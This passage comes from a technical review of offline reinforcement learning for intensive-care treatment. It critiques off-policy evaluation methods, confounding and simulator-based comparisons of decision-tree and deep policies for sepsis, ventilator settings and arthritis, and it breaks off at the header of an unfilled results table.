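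Small effective samples can also push estimates upwards when most patients survive. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, 94.1% of which ended in survival, and scored survival as 100 and death as 0. Estimates for its candidate policies approached 100 as the effective sample size shrank. An estimate that depends on a single patient will be 100 if that patient lived, as about 94% did. Short records also match a policy more easily than long ones, and survivors had shorter stays (46 hours on average, compared with 61 for those who died). In the main set of 16 test results, the highest estimate, 97.6, had the smallest effective sample size, 26. The 95% interval included the clinicians' value of 94.1 for 15 of the 16 results.

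All this can favour either trees or networks. A deep policy that departs from practice has few matching records, so it may look excellent by chance, especially if its developers trained many versions and kept the best. A tree that copies most of what clinicians do, like those of Matsson and colleagues for arthritis and sepsis, has many more. Its estimate is tighter, so a small gain from the tree can be statistically clear when a larger gain from the network is not. But the tree's estimated value will also be close to the clinicians', however good or bad its few departures are.

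The two policies also need the same preparation. Sun and Tang blend 10% of the clinicians' behaviour into each learned policy, so that a disagreement with the clinicians multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of removing the record. If a study did this only for the network, the network would have a larger effective sample size for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

A large effective sample size is no guarantee either. Volkers and colleagues rewarded a large effective sample size directly during training, and the resulting policies had one but were no closer to what clinicians did. Penalising the difference between the learned policy and the clinicians' policy worked better on new patients. Even so, they found no policy that consistently outperformed clinicians.

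### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can use a patient's record even after the policy and the doctor disagree. It works like Q-learning, except that the target uses the next action that the policy under evaluation would take, not the action with the highest Q-value. Each round fits a new set of Q-values to targets calculated from the last:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

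After enough rounds, the policy's estimated value is the average over the patients' starting states:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_a \pi(a\mid s_{i,0})\,Q(s_{i,0},a)$$

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment, gives a simpler formula that uses the Q-values of the clinicians' policy instead. The formula estimates the outcome if the new policy made one decision and clinicians made all the later ones, which can be very different from the outcome of following the new policy throughout.

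FQE assumes that the state contains what matters about the patient's past, that the chosen model can represent the true Q-values, and that the records include enough examples of the policy's treatments. Where examples are missing, the network fills in a value from other doses and other patients, and FQE has no built-in warning, such as a low effective sample size, that the estimate may be unreliable. The impossible values in Kondrup and colleagues' ventilator study came from FQE.

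Combining the two methods gives some protection. The doubly robust estimate for sequences starts from FQE's answer and adds a weighted correction for its error at each step:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{FQE}} + \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i \tilde w_{i,t}\Big[r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big]$$

The weight w̃<sub>i,t</sub> is the patient's importance weight up to step t, divided by the sum of all patients' weights. If FQE predicts too high a value for the patients with the largest weights, the bracketed term is negative on average and lowers the estimate. But when few patients were treated as the policy recommends, the correction is mostly noise.

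Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, applied both methods to the same policies. In their system, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight doses and a separate network picks one. They restricted the language model's output to the 25 valid doses, so each has a known probability, which the formulas above require and free text doesn't supply. They tested it on 500 MIMIC-III patients, with survival worth 1 and death −1 before discounting:

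| Policy | Doubly robust value | FQE value | ESS (out of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Q-network in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

A value of −1.498 is impossible on this scale. The Q-network scores much worse than clinicians by one method and better by the other. The language-model policy scores better than clinicians by both, and Pei and colleagues put more trust in agreement between the methods than in either alone. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the doubly robust estimate is built on FQE's predictions and one patient carries two-thirds of the final weight. The two methods also differ by 0.10 on the clinicians, whose results are known, and that gap is almost as large as the 0.12 improvement FQE estimates. The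 published intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out the variation from retraining the networks.

Even a network that Pei and colleagues trained only to copy clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences between two models of the same doctors compound over a patient's stay.

Pei and colleagues did use a method at a second hospital, in Beijing, that others could adopt. Before evaluating a policy q, they blended it with the estimated clinician policy π<sub>b</sub>:

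$$\pi_{\text{blend}} = \pi_b + \lambda\,(q - \pi_b)$$

They chose, from a fixed list, the largest λ that met several conditions on validation patients. At every time step, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of those patients, and no patient could carry more than 10% of the weight (with some allowance for small samples). They also reduced λ in any state where a ratio would otherwise have fallen outside 1/20 to 20. They didn't use the patients' outcomes to choose λ, so the choice couldn't favour a value that happened to give a good result. Among the 571 patients there, the estimated gain over clinicians shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

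Researchers could compare a tree and a network more reliably by blending each with the clinicians' policy in the same way. The estimates would then describe the blends, though. With λ at 0.1, each blend follows the clinicians' policy nine times out of ten, so a good result wouldn't show that the tree or network is safe on its own.

### Simulating the patients

The third method learns a model of the patients, which predicts the next state and the reward from the present state and treatment. Researchers then start M simulated patients in typical states, let the policy treat them, and average the results:

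$$\hat V_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r_{m,t}$$

A simulator can run any policy, including one that no doctor has followed, but its predictions for unusual treatments come from assumptions, as they do in ICU-Sepsis. Small errors also build up over a stay. If patients have a 98% chance of surviving each four-hour step under some policy and the simulator uses 99%, it predicts that 83% will survive 72 hours instead of the true 70%. The main comparison of trees and deep policies for ventilators relies on a simulator of this general kind, built by matching similar patients.

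Simulated patients are more reliable for testing evaluation methods, because the true value of each policy is known. *EpiCare*, a benchmark with simulated patients, tested five common off-policy evaluation methods, and several that are standard in medicine performed poorly.

### Causes that nobody recorded

All three methods fail if doctors acted on something that isn't in the records. Suppose 200 patients have identical readings, but half look worse to the doctor at the bedside. A vasopressor would raise survival from 50% to 60% for patients who look worse, and from 80% to 90% for the others. Doctors give it to 80 of the 100 who look worse and to 20 of the other 100.

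| | Survival in the records | True survival if all 200 got this treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 66% | 75% |
| No vasopressor | 74% | 65% |

The drug helps everyone, but the records make it look harmful. Importance sampling, FQE and a simulator would all rate withholding it as the better policy, because they all use the same 200 outcomes. The effective sample size would be an adequate 100 for either policy, and more records with the same flaw would only make the wrong answer more precise. Policies that depart further from practice are more exposed to such errors. If a policy always did what the doctors did, its value would be the recorded result.

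*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports this kind of false improvement in a national stroke registry. Rhee tested five families of offline algorithm and 14 reward designs on 44,894 patients who needed drugs to prevent blood clots. FQE showed a small improvement over physicians, with a p-value of 0.048. Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration to the reward lowered the p-value to 0.0002. The E-value, a standard sensitivity measure, was about 18, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden cause could explain the result. But the reward was confounded, and Rhee concluded that the learned policies brought no improvement.

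End-of-life care also causes trouble, because doctors withdraw treatment on purpose when a patient moves to comfort care, and a policy may learn to withdraw it from other patients with similar readings. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports that FQE can't detect this. If the records contain few similar patients who stayed on treatment, FQE has little data to show that continuing treatment would have led to better outcomes.

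### Treatments that come before the readings

Timing errors can make a state include information from the future. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at nine o'clock, a doctor starts a vasopressor at half past, and the pressure is back to normal by ten. The average pressure from eight to noon includes the recovery. If the state and the action both come from this four-hour window, doctors will seem to give vasopressors to patients with good blood pressure. A policy learned from such data needs readings that a doctor at the bedside wouldn't have yet. The estimate of the doctors' behaviour is also wrong, which distorts the importance weights.

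Sun and Tang, like Pei and colleagues, avoid the error by pairing each state with the treatment in the next window. *Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, examines the effects of this misalignment in sepsis research. Luo and colleagues corrected a related fault in the usual sepsis variables, which counted the fluid given in the current four hours as part of both the patient's state and the action.

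The length of the time step also matters. Nearly all sepsis studies have copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, but Sun and Tang compared them with steps of one, two and eight hours on the same patients. They selected a separate policy for each combination of training and evaluation steps. Among the policies learned with one-hour steps, the one selected for one-hour data had an effective sample size of 48, and the one selected for eight-hour data had 341. Longer steps give a policy fewer chances to disagree with clinicians, but they hide what happened within each step. Policies learned with one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but the intervals are as wide as those above, so this is weak evidence that they are better for patients.

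Fixed time steps of any length may also hide a danger until a policy is used on the ward, where decisions come at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that policies trained on regular steps adapted poorly to irregular ones. Standard evaluation didn't reveal this when the test records had been resampled in the same way.

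### Random doses as a test

Luo and colleagues argue that every study should include some deliberately naive policies. They compared deep methods, including CQL, with policies that dose at random, give no drugs, give the maximum dose or alternate, and with a network trained only to imitate doctors. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, using nine metrics and three reward designs. The ranking changed with the metric and the reward, and in some cases random dosing beat the reinforcement learning policies. Random dosing is not a plausible way to treat patients, so a metric that scores it above those policies can't be trusted to rank the others, including those that score highest.

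The choice of reward can matter just as much. Roggeveen and colleagues evaluated 138,240 ventilator policies, of which 17,182 performed well under the reward used to train them. When they changed the balance between short-term goals, such as oxygen levels, and final outcomes, such as survival, 44% of the 17,182 no longer performed well. This check removes policies whose good performance depends on one arbitrary choice of weights, but it can't detect hidden confounding.

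The naive policies "give no drugs" and "give the maximum dose" are both trees with a single leaf. If either scores as well as a deep network on a study's metric, we learn little about a depth-3 tree from finding that it also matches the network.

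## Did a shallow tree match deep reinforcement learning in setting ventilators?

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025) made the main direct comparison for ventilators, testing CQI trees against CQL and behaviour cloning. In their simulations, a depth-5 tree kept almost as many patients above 95% oxygen saturation as CQL did, and it never chose the settings most likely to injure the lungs. But every policy scored above 98% on saturation, even behaviour cloning, which only copies doctors. Most of the available reward came from avoiding high settings, so a tree can do well on this test without having learned much about individual patients.

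### Patients, settings and reward

A ventilator pushes air and extra oxygen into the lungs of patients who can't breathe well enough on their own. The policies choose three settings every four hours:

- Tidal volume is the size of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight. Large breaths can overstretch and inflame the lungs.
- PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath, which keeps the air sacs from collapsing.
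- FiO<sub>2</sub> is the share of oxygen in the gas, from 21% in ordinary air to 100%. Too much oxygen is also harmful.

Lee and colleagues divided these into seven, four and seven levels, which gives 196 combinations. Their records cover 10,739 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III, each at least 24 hours long and cut off after 72 hours. A fifth of these, about 2,148, formed the test set. They chose patients much as Peine and colleagues (2021) did. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, the 2021 paper, introduced VentAI, a system that used Q-learning to learn how to set the same three settings to prevent deaths.

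*Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation*, the team's earlier paper on the same problem, lists the policies' eleven inputs. Ten were age, weight, sepsis, heart rate, breathing rate, systolic blood pressure, mean airway pressure, carbon dioxide in the blood, oxygen saturation (SpO<sub>2</sub>) and the P/F ratio, which compares the oxygen in the blood with the oxygen supplied and is low when the lungs are damaged. The eleventh was a score for the patient's risk of death.

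VentAI aimed at survival, but Lee and colleagues rewarded oxygen saturation:

$$r_t = \Delta\text{SpO}_2\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{both readings below 95\%}\} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{high volume}\} \;-\; \beta\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{high FiO}_2\}$$

ΔSpO<sub>2</sub> is the change over one step in percentage points, and the penalties α and β are 0.375 and 0.75. A rise from 91% to 93% earns a reward of 2, or 1.25 if it took high oxygen. A rise from 93% to 96% earns nothing because the second reading is above 95%.

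The penalties were meant to apply to volumes above 10 mL/kg and FiO<sub>2</sub> above 60%, but because each level covers a range of settings, they begin at 9.12 mL/kg and 55%.

In the earlier paper, the team trained CQL with several penalty values and kept the ones that best balanced saturation against high settings. They then trained the trees with the same values. This may have favored CQL slightly, since other penalties might have suited the trees better.

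### A simulator built from similar patients

Each policy treated simulated versions of the test patients. To predict a patient's next readings, the simulator finds recorded steps in which a similar patient had similar settings, and averages what happened next:

$$\hat{s}' = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s'_i}{\sum_i w_i + \lambda}$$

Here s′<sub>i</sub> is the patient's condition after recorded step i. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is a product of terms that measure how closely the patient's condition, the three settings and the risk score match those in the recorded step, and it is zero if any of these differs too much. Suppose only two recorded steps have nonzero weights. One has a weight of 0.6 and led to a saturation of 98%, and the other has a weight of 0.2 and led to 94%. If we ignore the very small constant λ, the prediction is (0.6 × 98 + 0.2 × 94) / 0.8 = 97%.

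In the 2025 version, the simulator compares patients on 15 variables in four groups: breathing, circulation, blood gases and everything else. Its saturation predictions were off by 1.56 points on average.

The risk score is supposed to deal with confounding. A logistic regression predicts death within 90 days from the patient's first readings, using variables that the policy can't see, and the simulator matches patients on the predicted risk. Lee and colleagues call this a propensity score, although it predicts death instead of treatment. It didn't predict death very well in the earlier paper, where its AUROC was 0.658. In about a third of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the survivor the higher risk. Matching on it therefore probably leaves much of the confounding in place.

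Averaging also hides bad outcomes. Suppose half of the patients similar to a given patient fell to 92% and the other half rose to 100%. The simulator moves its patient to 96%, so it shows nobody dropping below 95%. After up to 18 such steps, readings will tend to cluster in the normal range. This may partly explain why all seven policies kept nearly everyone above 95%.

Settings that doctors never tried cause a different problem. If no recorded step is close enough, every weight is zero, so the formula returns zero. If Lee and colleagues standardised the variables, as is usual when measuring such distances, zero represents an average patient, and untried settings would appear to turn a very sick patient into an average one.

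### The results for seven policies

Lee and colleagues trained CQL and the trees with and without penalties, and limited the trees to a depth of 3 or 5. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages, assuming they simulated all 2,148 test episodes.

| Policy | Episodes ending at 95% or above | Mean SpO<sub>2</sub> change in the other episodes | Steps with high volume | Steps with high FiO<sub>2</sub> | Episodes ending below 95% |
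|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 98.10% | −0.47 | 24.19% | 25.57% | about 41 |
| CQL, no penalties | 98.99% | +0.04 | 15.63% | 37.68% | about 22 |
| CQL, penalties | 99.87% | +0.63 | 0.76% | 11.75% | about 3 |
| Depth-3 tree, no penalties | 99.75% | −0.32 | 1.22% | 60.86% | about 5 |
| Depth-3 tree, penalties | 99.03% | −1.19 | 0% | 0% | about 21 |
| Depth-5 tree, no penalties | 100% | none to average | 0.86% | 99.25% | 0 |
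| Depth-5 tree, penalties | 99.70% | −1.87 | 0% | 0% | about 6 |

The abstract calls the tree's performance "comparable" to that of deep reinforcement learning. This is true on the first measure, where the depth-5 tree with penalties and the matching CQL policy differ by about four episodes in 2,148. But behaviour cloning is less than two points behind them, and 87% of patients started above 95% anyway. The measure is also a weak guide to which policy is best for patients, because the only perfect score belongs to a tree that gave high oxygen at 99.25% of steps, which would be poor care.

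The tree did better than CQL on high settings. But a good policy should sometimes choose high settings, because patients with badly damaged lungs may need 80% oxygen. Neither penalised tree ever gave 55% or more. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these trees are less effective for patients who need aggressive treatment.

They base this on the third column, where the tree does worse than CQL (−1.87 against +0.63). These averages come from about six and three episodes, respectively. If the changes in such episodes have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

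The two averages also cover different patients, because each policy's average includes only the patients who ended below 95% under that policy. A patient who goes from 90% to 94% counts as +4, and one who goes from 97% to 94% counts as −3. If a policy raises every patient who starts low to above 95%, its average includes only patients who started high and fell, so the average is negative even though the policy helped the patients who most needed oxygen. The tree's −1.87 could come from a policy like that, or from one that let sick patients get worse. Comparing the policies on the same patients, such as the roughly 280 in the test set who started at 95% or below, would have been more informative.

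The rest of the paper doesn't make clear what "comparable" means. In discussing the cost of interpretability, the paper reports that performance improves from the depth-3 tree to the depth-5 tree to CQL. It concludes that both CQL and CQI raised saturation more than behaviour cloning did while using aggressive settings less often, but none of the four trees in the table does both. The penalised trees have lower averages than behaviour cloning, and the unpenalised ones used high oxygen far more often.

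The same sentence appears in the conclusion of the 2024 paper, where the results support "comparable" better than anything in the later table does. In that version, the reward counted every change in saturation, whether above or below 95%, and the average gain covered all patients. The penalised depth-5 tree gained 0.55 points per episode with no high settings. Penalised CQL also gained 0.55, with high oxygen at 17% of steps, and behaviour cloning gained 0.50.

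The support is still weak, because the results changed so much between the two versions. Training with penalties raised CQL's use of high oxygen from 6.6% of steps to 17.2% in the 2024 paper, but lowered it from 37.68% to 11.75% in the 2025 version. Even behaviour cloning, which ignores the reward, used high volumes at 12% of steps in the first version and 24% in the second. The two versions may count borderline settings differently, which could explain part of the change. Whatever the cause, the details of the set-up affected these numbers more than the choice between a tree and a network.

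### Three evaluation methods, three rankings

Lee and colleagues also compared their simulator with fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling. Each favoured different policies:

- Fitted Q-evaluation rated the CQL policies above the trees consistently.
- Weighted importance sampling rated CQL without penalties as particularly poor.
- The simulator preferred the policy trained with penalties in every pair.

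Lee and colleagues note that the first result fits their intuition that more complex models achieve better outcomes. But fitted Q-evaluation also produced the impossible values in Kondrup and colleagues' study, so its higher estimates for deep networks are weak evidence for that intuition.

Importance sampling can use very little of the data here. If doctors chose the tree's exact combination of settings at a quarter of all steps, independently each time, only about one episode in 4,100 would match the tree for a full day, and the test set has 2,148 episodes. The true number of matches is probably higher, because doctors often leave a ventilator's settings unchanged for hours, but it is unlikely to be large.

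The simulator scores penalised policies higher, and Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that it matches clinical judgement. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the simulator's scores take the penalties into account. If so, policies trained to avoid penalties should score higher whatever happens to the patients.

### Would one gentle setting score as well?

For a 72-hour stay with 18 steps and no discounting, the reward formula and the rates in the table give estimated penalties of about 5.1 points for behaviour cloning, 1.6 for CQL with penalties, and zero for the penalised trees.

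Raising oxygen saturation can add far fewer points. A patient who starts above 95% and stays there scores zero, while one who starts at 90% can gain almost 5 points by climbing to just under 95%. Crossing 95% adds nothing. Only 13% of patients start at 95% or below, so even if all of them started at 90% and made this climb, the average gain would be about 0.65 points per patient. For a policy that begins by imitating doctors, avoiding penalties is therefore worth about eight times as much as raising saturation.

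The formula also has a loophole that can reward a policy for letting a patient get worse and then recover. If a patient drops from 96% to 90%, the policy loses no points, because the fall crosses 95%. Recovering to 94% then earns 4 points, and returning to 96% doesn't change the score. The policy ends up with 4 points more than if it had kept the patient at 96% throughout. Nothing in the results suggests that any policy exploited this.

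Since penalties matter so much, a policy that gives everyone the same moderate settings, such as those used in ordinary practice, could do very well. Wiki Journal Club's summary of the VentAI study lists the starting settings of its MIMIC-III patients as a tidal volume of 8.3 mL/kg, a PEEP of 6 and an FiO<sub>2</sub> of 46%. Neither the volume nor the oxygen is high enough to be penalised. A tree with a single leaf that always chose this combination would avoid high settings every time, as the penalised trees do.

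None of the seven policies kept the ventilator at constant settings, so the effect of doing so on saturation is unknown. The closest evidence is the penalised depth-3 tree in the 2024 paper, which tended to choose one particular level for each setting. It gained 0.30 points of saturation per episode, compared with 0.55 for the depth-5 tree. That difference is small compared with the simulator's average error, which was 1.40 points per step in that version. Testing a one-leaf tree, which always chooses the same settings, in the same simulator would quickly show how much the other leaves contribute.

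### A benchmark without a tree

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) compared seven offline algorithms, including CQL and behaviour cloning. They did not test a decision tree. They used 10,633 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and 3,877 from eICU, a database that covers many American hospitals. The policies set the oxygen level and the ventilator's breathing rate every hour.

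Chang and Kuo's simulator also relies on similar patients. It finds the 100 recorded moments most like the present one, keeps those with the chosen settings, and averages the changes that followed. If none of the 100 had those settings, it flags the choice as anomalous and stops the run. Lee and colleagues' formula has no such check. Chang and Kuo point out that theirs can flag a sensible choice, because a rare one may also have no match. They had 368,169 recorded examples to cover an estimated 50 trillion possible observations.

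The policies' main goal was to get patients to meet the guidelines for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube, for six hours in a row. These are some of the results for 100 severely ill starting states from MIMIC-IV:

| Policy | Met the guidelines | Average hours to meet them | Anomalous choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician policy | 39% | 55.4 | 2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 92% | 19.7 | 8% |
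| CQL | 95% | 17.2 | 5% |
| Double deep Q-network | 95% | 16.0 | 5% |

Chang and Kuo conclude that reinforcement learning outperforms the physician policy. But behaviour cloning accounts for 53 of the 56 points between the physician policy and CQL, and a policy that imitates doctors shouldn't score so much higher than the doctors themselves.

The most likely explanation is that the two policies use the same records differently. The physician policy is a distribution of recorded choices, and it produced 55 combinations of settings in these runs, while behaviour cloning produced 29. If the physician policy draws a new setting every hour, it will often interrupt a run of good hours by chance. With an 80% chance of an acceptable oxygen setting each hour, it would produce six acceptable hours in a row only 26% of the time. A policy that always picks the most common choice avoids this, and so do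 real doctors, because they don't redraw their settings every hour.

This leaves CQL three points ahead of imitation, or three patients in 100. With so few starting states, that difference could be due to chance. CQL also got patients to the target about two and a half hours sooner.

A constant setting would be a useful comparison here too. The guidelines that Chang and Kuo cite require a saturation of at least 88% with an FiO<sub>2</sub> of 50% or less. FiO<sub>2</sub> is one of the two settings the policy controls, so the policy can meet part of the target by turning the oxygen down. For patients whose saturation stays at 88% or above, a one-leaf tree that always chose 40% oxygen would meet that part every hour.

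A deep method chosen for its results at one hospital may do much worse elsewhere, as the eICU results show. Soft actor-critic, another deep algorithm, met the guidelines for 94% of severely ill patients on MIMIC-IV but only 7% on eICU, where 69% of its runs involved an anomalous choice. CQL met the guidelines for 93% of severely ill patients on eICU.

### VentPilot and real patients' outcomes

VentPilot is an offline reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings and takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences. Its developers, from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and two New York institutions, compared its recommendations with what happened to real patients in a study published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, sets out the results in the Nonalgorithmic essay *VentPilot's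 ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

The study included 4,296 adults and used data from 3,002 of them for development. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had more ventilator-free days, meaning days alive and off the ventilator. The difference was 5.0 days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 days among 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. VentPilot also scored higher than the clinicians in fitted Q-evaluation, a separate analysis that used the study's own reward scale.

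Bihorac stresses that the extra days are an association, because nobody assigned patients to follow VentPilot's advice. As in the AI Clinician study, the patients whose care matched the advice may have been easier to treat. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. In it, 100 patients with mild lung disease average 20 ventilator-free days, and 100 with severe disease average 10. The settings make no difference to either group, but 70 of the mild patients and 30 of the severe ones happen to get the settings that a policy recommends. Patients who match the policy then average 17 ventilator-free days and the others average 13, a four-day difference even though the policy has no effect.

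The VentPilot comparison used weights to adjust for such differences, but weights can correct only for differences that appear in the records. A one-leaf tree that always chose the same gentle setting would benefit from the same bias, because doctors can keep patients with healthier lungs on gentle settings. VentPilot's result would therefore be easier to interpret if the study had included such a tree in the weighted comparison.

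*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a 2026 protocol, describes an observational study at several hospitals that will record, during treatment, how much of the time clinicians' ventilator settings fall within the ranges an AI system recommends. This avoids the uncertainty of a simulator, but the primary endpoint is agreement with clinicians, and a system can agree with them most of the time without improving on their care.

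## Can a tree that follows most clinicians do better than reinforcement learning?

In both ventilator simulators, behaviour cloning came within a few points of CQL on the main measure. That suggests researchers could get a readable policy much more simply, by fitting a tree to clinicians' choices and recommending the most common choice in each leaf. Such a policy can differ from ordinary practice because clinicians don't all treat similar patients alike. If 60% of the patients in a leaf received one drug and 40% another, the policy recommends the first for everyone.

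A tree that follows most clinicians has a clearly higher estimated value than current practice for rheumatoid arthritis and a slightly higher one for sepsis. Deep Q-learning's estimated value for sepsis is higher still, but that estimate depends on one or two patients, and a policy that doses at random has an even higher one.

### Trees that describe what clinicians do

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fitted trees to clinicians' decisions in order to describe medical practice rather than change it. The main difficulty was accounting for the patient's history, which an ordinary tree ignores unless someone adds variables that summarise it.

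POETREE uses blurred tests like those of the differentiable trees described earlier. Each leaf stores the probability of each action, a prediction of the patient's next readings, and a short list of numbers that summarises the history so far. These numbers go back into the same tree at the next visit. The probability of taking the right-hand branch at a test is

$$p = \sigma\big(b + w_h\cdot h_t + w_z\cdot z_t\big)$$

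where h<sub>t</sub> is the history summary, z<sub>t</sub> the present readings, and b and the w's are numbers that the tree learns. At any given visit the history part is a constant, so all it does is move the cut-off. Suppose a test on temperature has a weight of 1 and b is −38.5. A patient with no relevant history goes right above 38.5 °C. If earlier signs of infection add 0.5, the cut-off falls to 38.0. A reader therefore sees an ordinary-looking tree whose cut-offs change from visit to visit.

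Pace and colleagues tested POETREE on two sets of real decisions: whether doctors ordered a brain scan for 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study, and whether they prescribed antibiotics to 4,222 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. They also asked five British clinicians to rate each model out of ten for how well they could understand it.

| Model | Readability | AUROC, scans | AUROC, antibiotics |
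|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The version of POETREE that predicts scans better than the network is hard to read, because it combines all the measurements in every test. It scored an AUROC of 0.62. To make the tree readable, Pace and colleagues kept only the measurement with the largest weight in each test, which lowered the AUROC for scans to 0.59, the same as the network's. For antibiotics, the same simplification reduced the share of correct predictions from 79.9% to 75.9%. None of these models predicts scans well, since guessing would score 0.5.

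*How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, 2024) compared ways of summarising patient history on four clinical tasks, including arthritis and sepsis. Readable models with hand-made variables did substantially worse than black-box models when they ignored history, but a few recent values and simple running totals were enough to make them competitive.

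### From a description to a recommendation

In July 2025, Matsson and colleagues turned this kind of description into a policy. They fit a tree to clinicians' choices, which gives an estimated probability μ̂(a | s) for each treatment in each leaf. The policy keeps the k commonest treatments and drops the rest:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \begin{cases}\hat\mu(a\mid s)/Z_k & \text{if } a \text{ is among the } k \text{ commonest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

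Z<sub>k</sub> is the combined share of the k treatments that remain. Suppose clinicians treated the patients in a leaf with drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 20%. With k = 1, every patient in the leaf gets A. With k = 2, the probabilities are 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. In practice, the clinician would use these probabilities as a guide when choosing between A and B.

The rule also keeps importance weights small. When a patient's recorded treatment is among the k most common, that decision multiplies the patient's weight by 1/Z<sub>k</sub>. If the most common dose in each leaf has a share of 55%, a patient who matches the policy six times has a weight of about 36. If a reinforcement learning policy chose doses with a share of 5%, a patient who matched it six times would have a weight of 64 million.

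A second version of the policy also uses outcomes. Among the k most common treatments in a leaf, it chooses the one whose recipients had the best average outcome. This brings back some of the problems of reinforcement learning on a smaller scale, because a treatment may look best when only a few patients received it and happened to do well, or when doctors gave it to healthier patients. Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden differences between patients in the same leaf could bias this version's estimated value upwards.

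### Whether to switch, and to what

Patients with arthritis usually stay on the same drug from one visit to the next. A single tree fitted to their treatment spends its first tests on what the patient was taking before, then repeats much the same rules under each drug. Matsson and colleagues therefore fit two trees. One predicts whether the patient will switch, and the other, trained only on visits where a switch took place, predicts the new treatment. If c is the probability of a switch and q(a) is the second tree's probability for treatment a, then

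$$\hat\mu(a\mid s) = \begin{cases}1-c & \text{if } a \text{ is the present treatment}\\[4pt] c\,\dfrac{q(a)}{1-q(\text{present treatment})} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The division removes the current treatment from the second tree's options. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of switching, and the second tree assigns a probability of 40% to the current drug and 36% to another drug. Without the current drug, the other drug's probability is 0.36/0.60 = 60%, so the patient has a 20% × 60% = 12% chance of switching to it. A third tree handles the first decision, when most patients start a TNF inhibitor, a drug that blocks one of the proteins that cause the inflammation.

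When k = 1, this formula can produce a policy that keeps patients on a drug most doctors would have stopped. If doctors switched 60% of the patients in a group, 20% to each of three drugs, staying on the present drug would be the most common single choice, at 40%, and the policy would keep everyone on it. Choosing first whether to switch and then which drug to use would avoid this.

Matsson and colleagues also tried adding up to 50 percentage points to every group's probability of switching. For most values of k, this lowered the estimated disease activity further, but the estimates became much more variable. They advise checking whether the new probability in each leaf makes clinical sense, which is possible because the tree is readable.

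### Arthritis and sepsis

The arthritis data came from an American registry and covered 1,565 patients from their first biologic or targeted drug onwards. Patients had visits about every six months, and there were eight possible types of treatment. The reward at each visit was 10 minus the patient's next score on the clinical disease activity index, where higher scores are worse and 10 separates low from moderate activity. The sepsis data covered the first 24 hours for 11,482 patients from MIMIC-III and used the same doses and rewards as the AI Clinician. Matsson and colleagues repeated all the experiments on 50 random splits into training and test patients.

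They first checked how well each model predicted clinicians' choices, with AUROC given here as a percentage:

| Model | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 92.0 | 86.9 |
| Switch and treatment trees | 92.8 | 86.0 |
| The same, plus a tree for the first decision | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| Recurrent neural network | 91.8 | 88.1 |

The three trees beat the network in arthritis but did slightly worse in sepsis, where doctors adjust doses continuously and a "switch" is less meaningful. The arthritis scores are high partly because "no change" is usually a good guess. Matsson and colleagues allowed the trees a depth of up to 9 and required each leaf to hold at least 1% of the training examples, so a single tree could have dozens of leaves.

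They then built policies from the three-tree model and estimated the policies' values by weighted importance sampling. They compared these with four reinforcement learning policies, including one from batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions that clinicians were likely to take. The ranges in brackets are interquartile, so they cover only the middle half of the 50 splits. ESS is the effective sample size.

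| Policy | Arthritis value | ESS | Sepsis value | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
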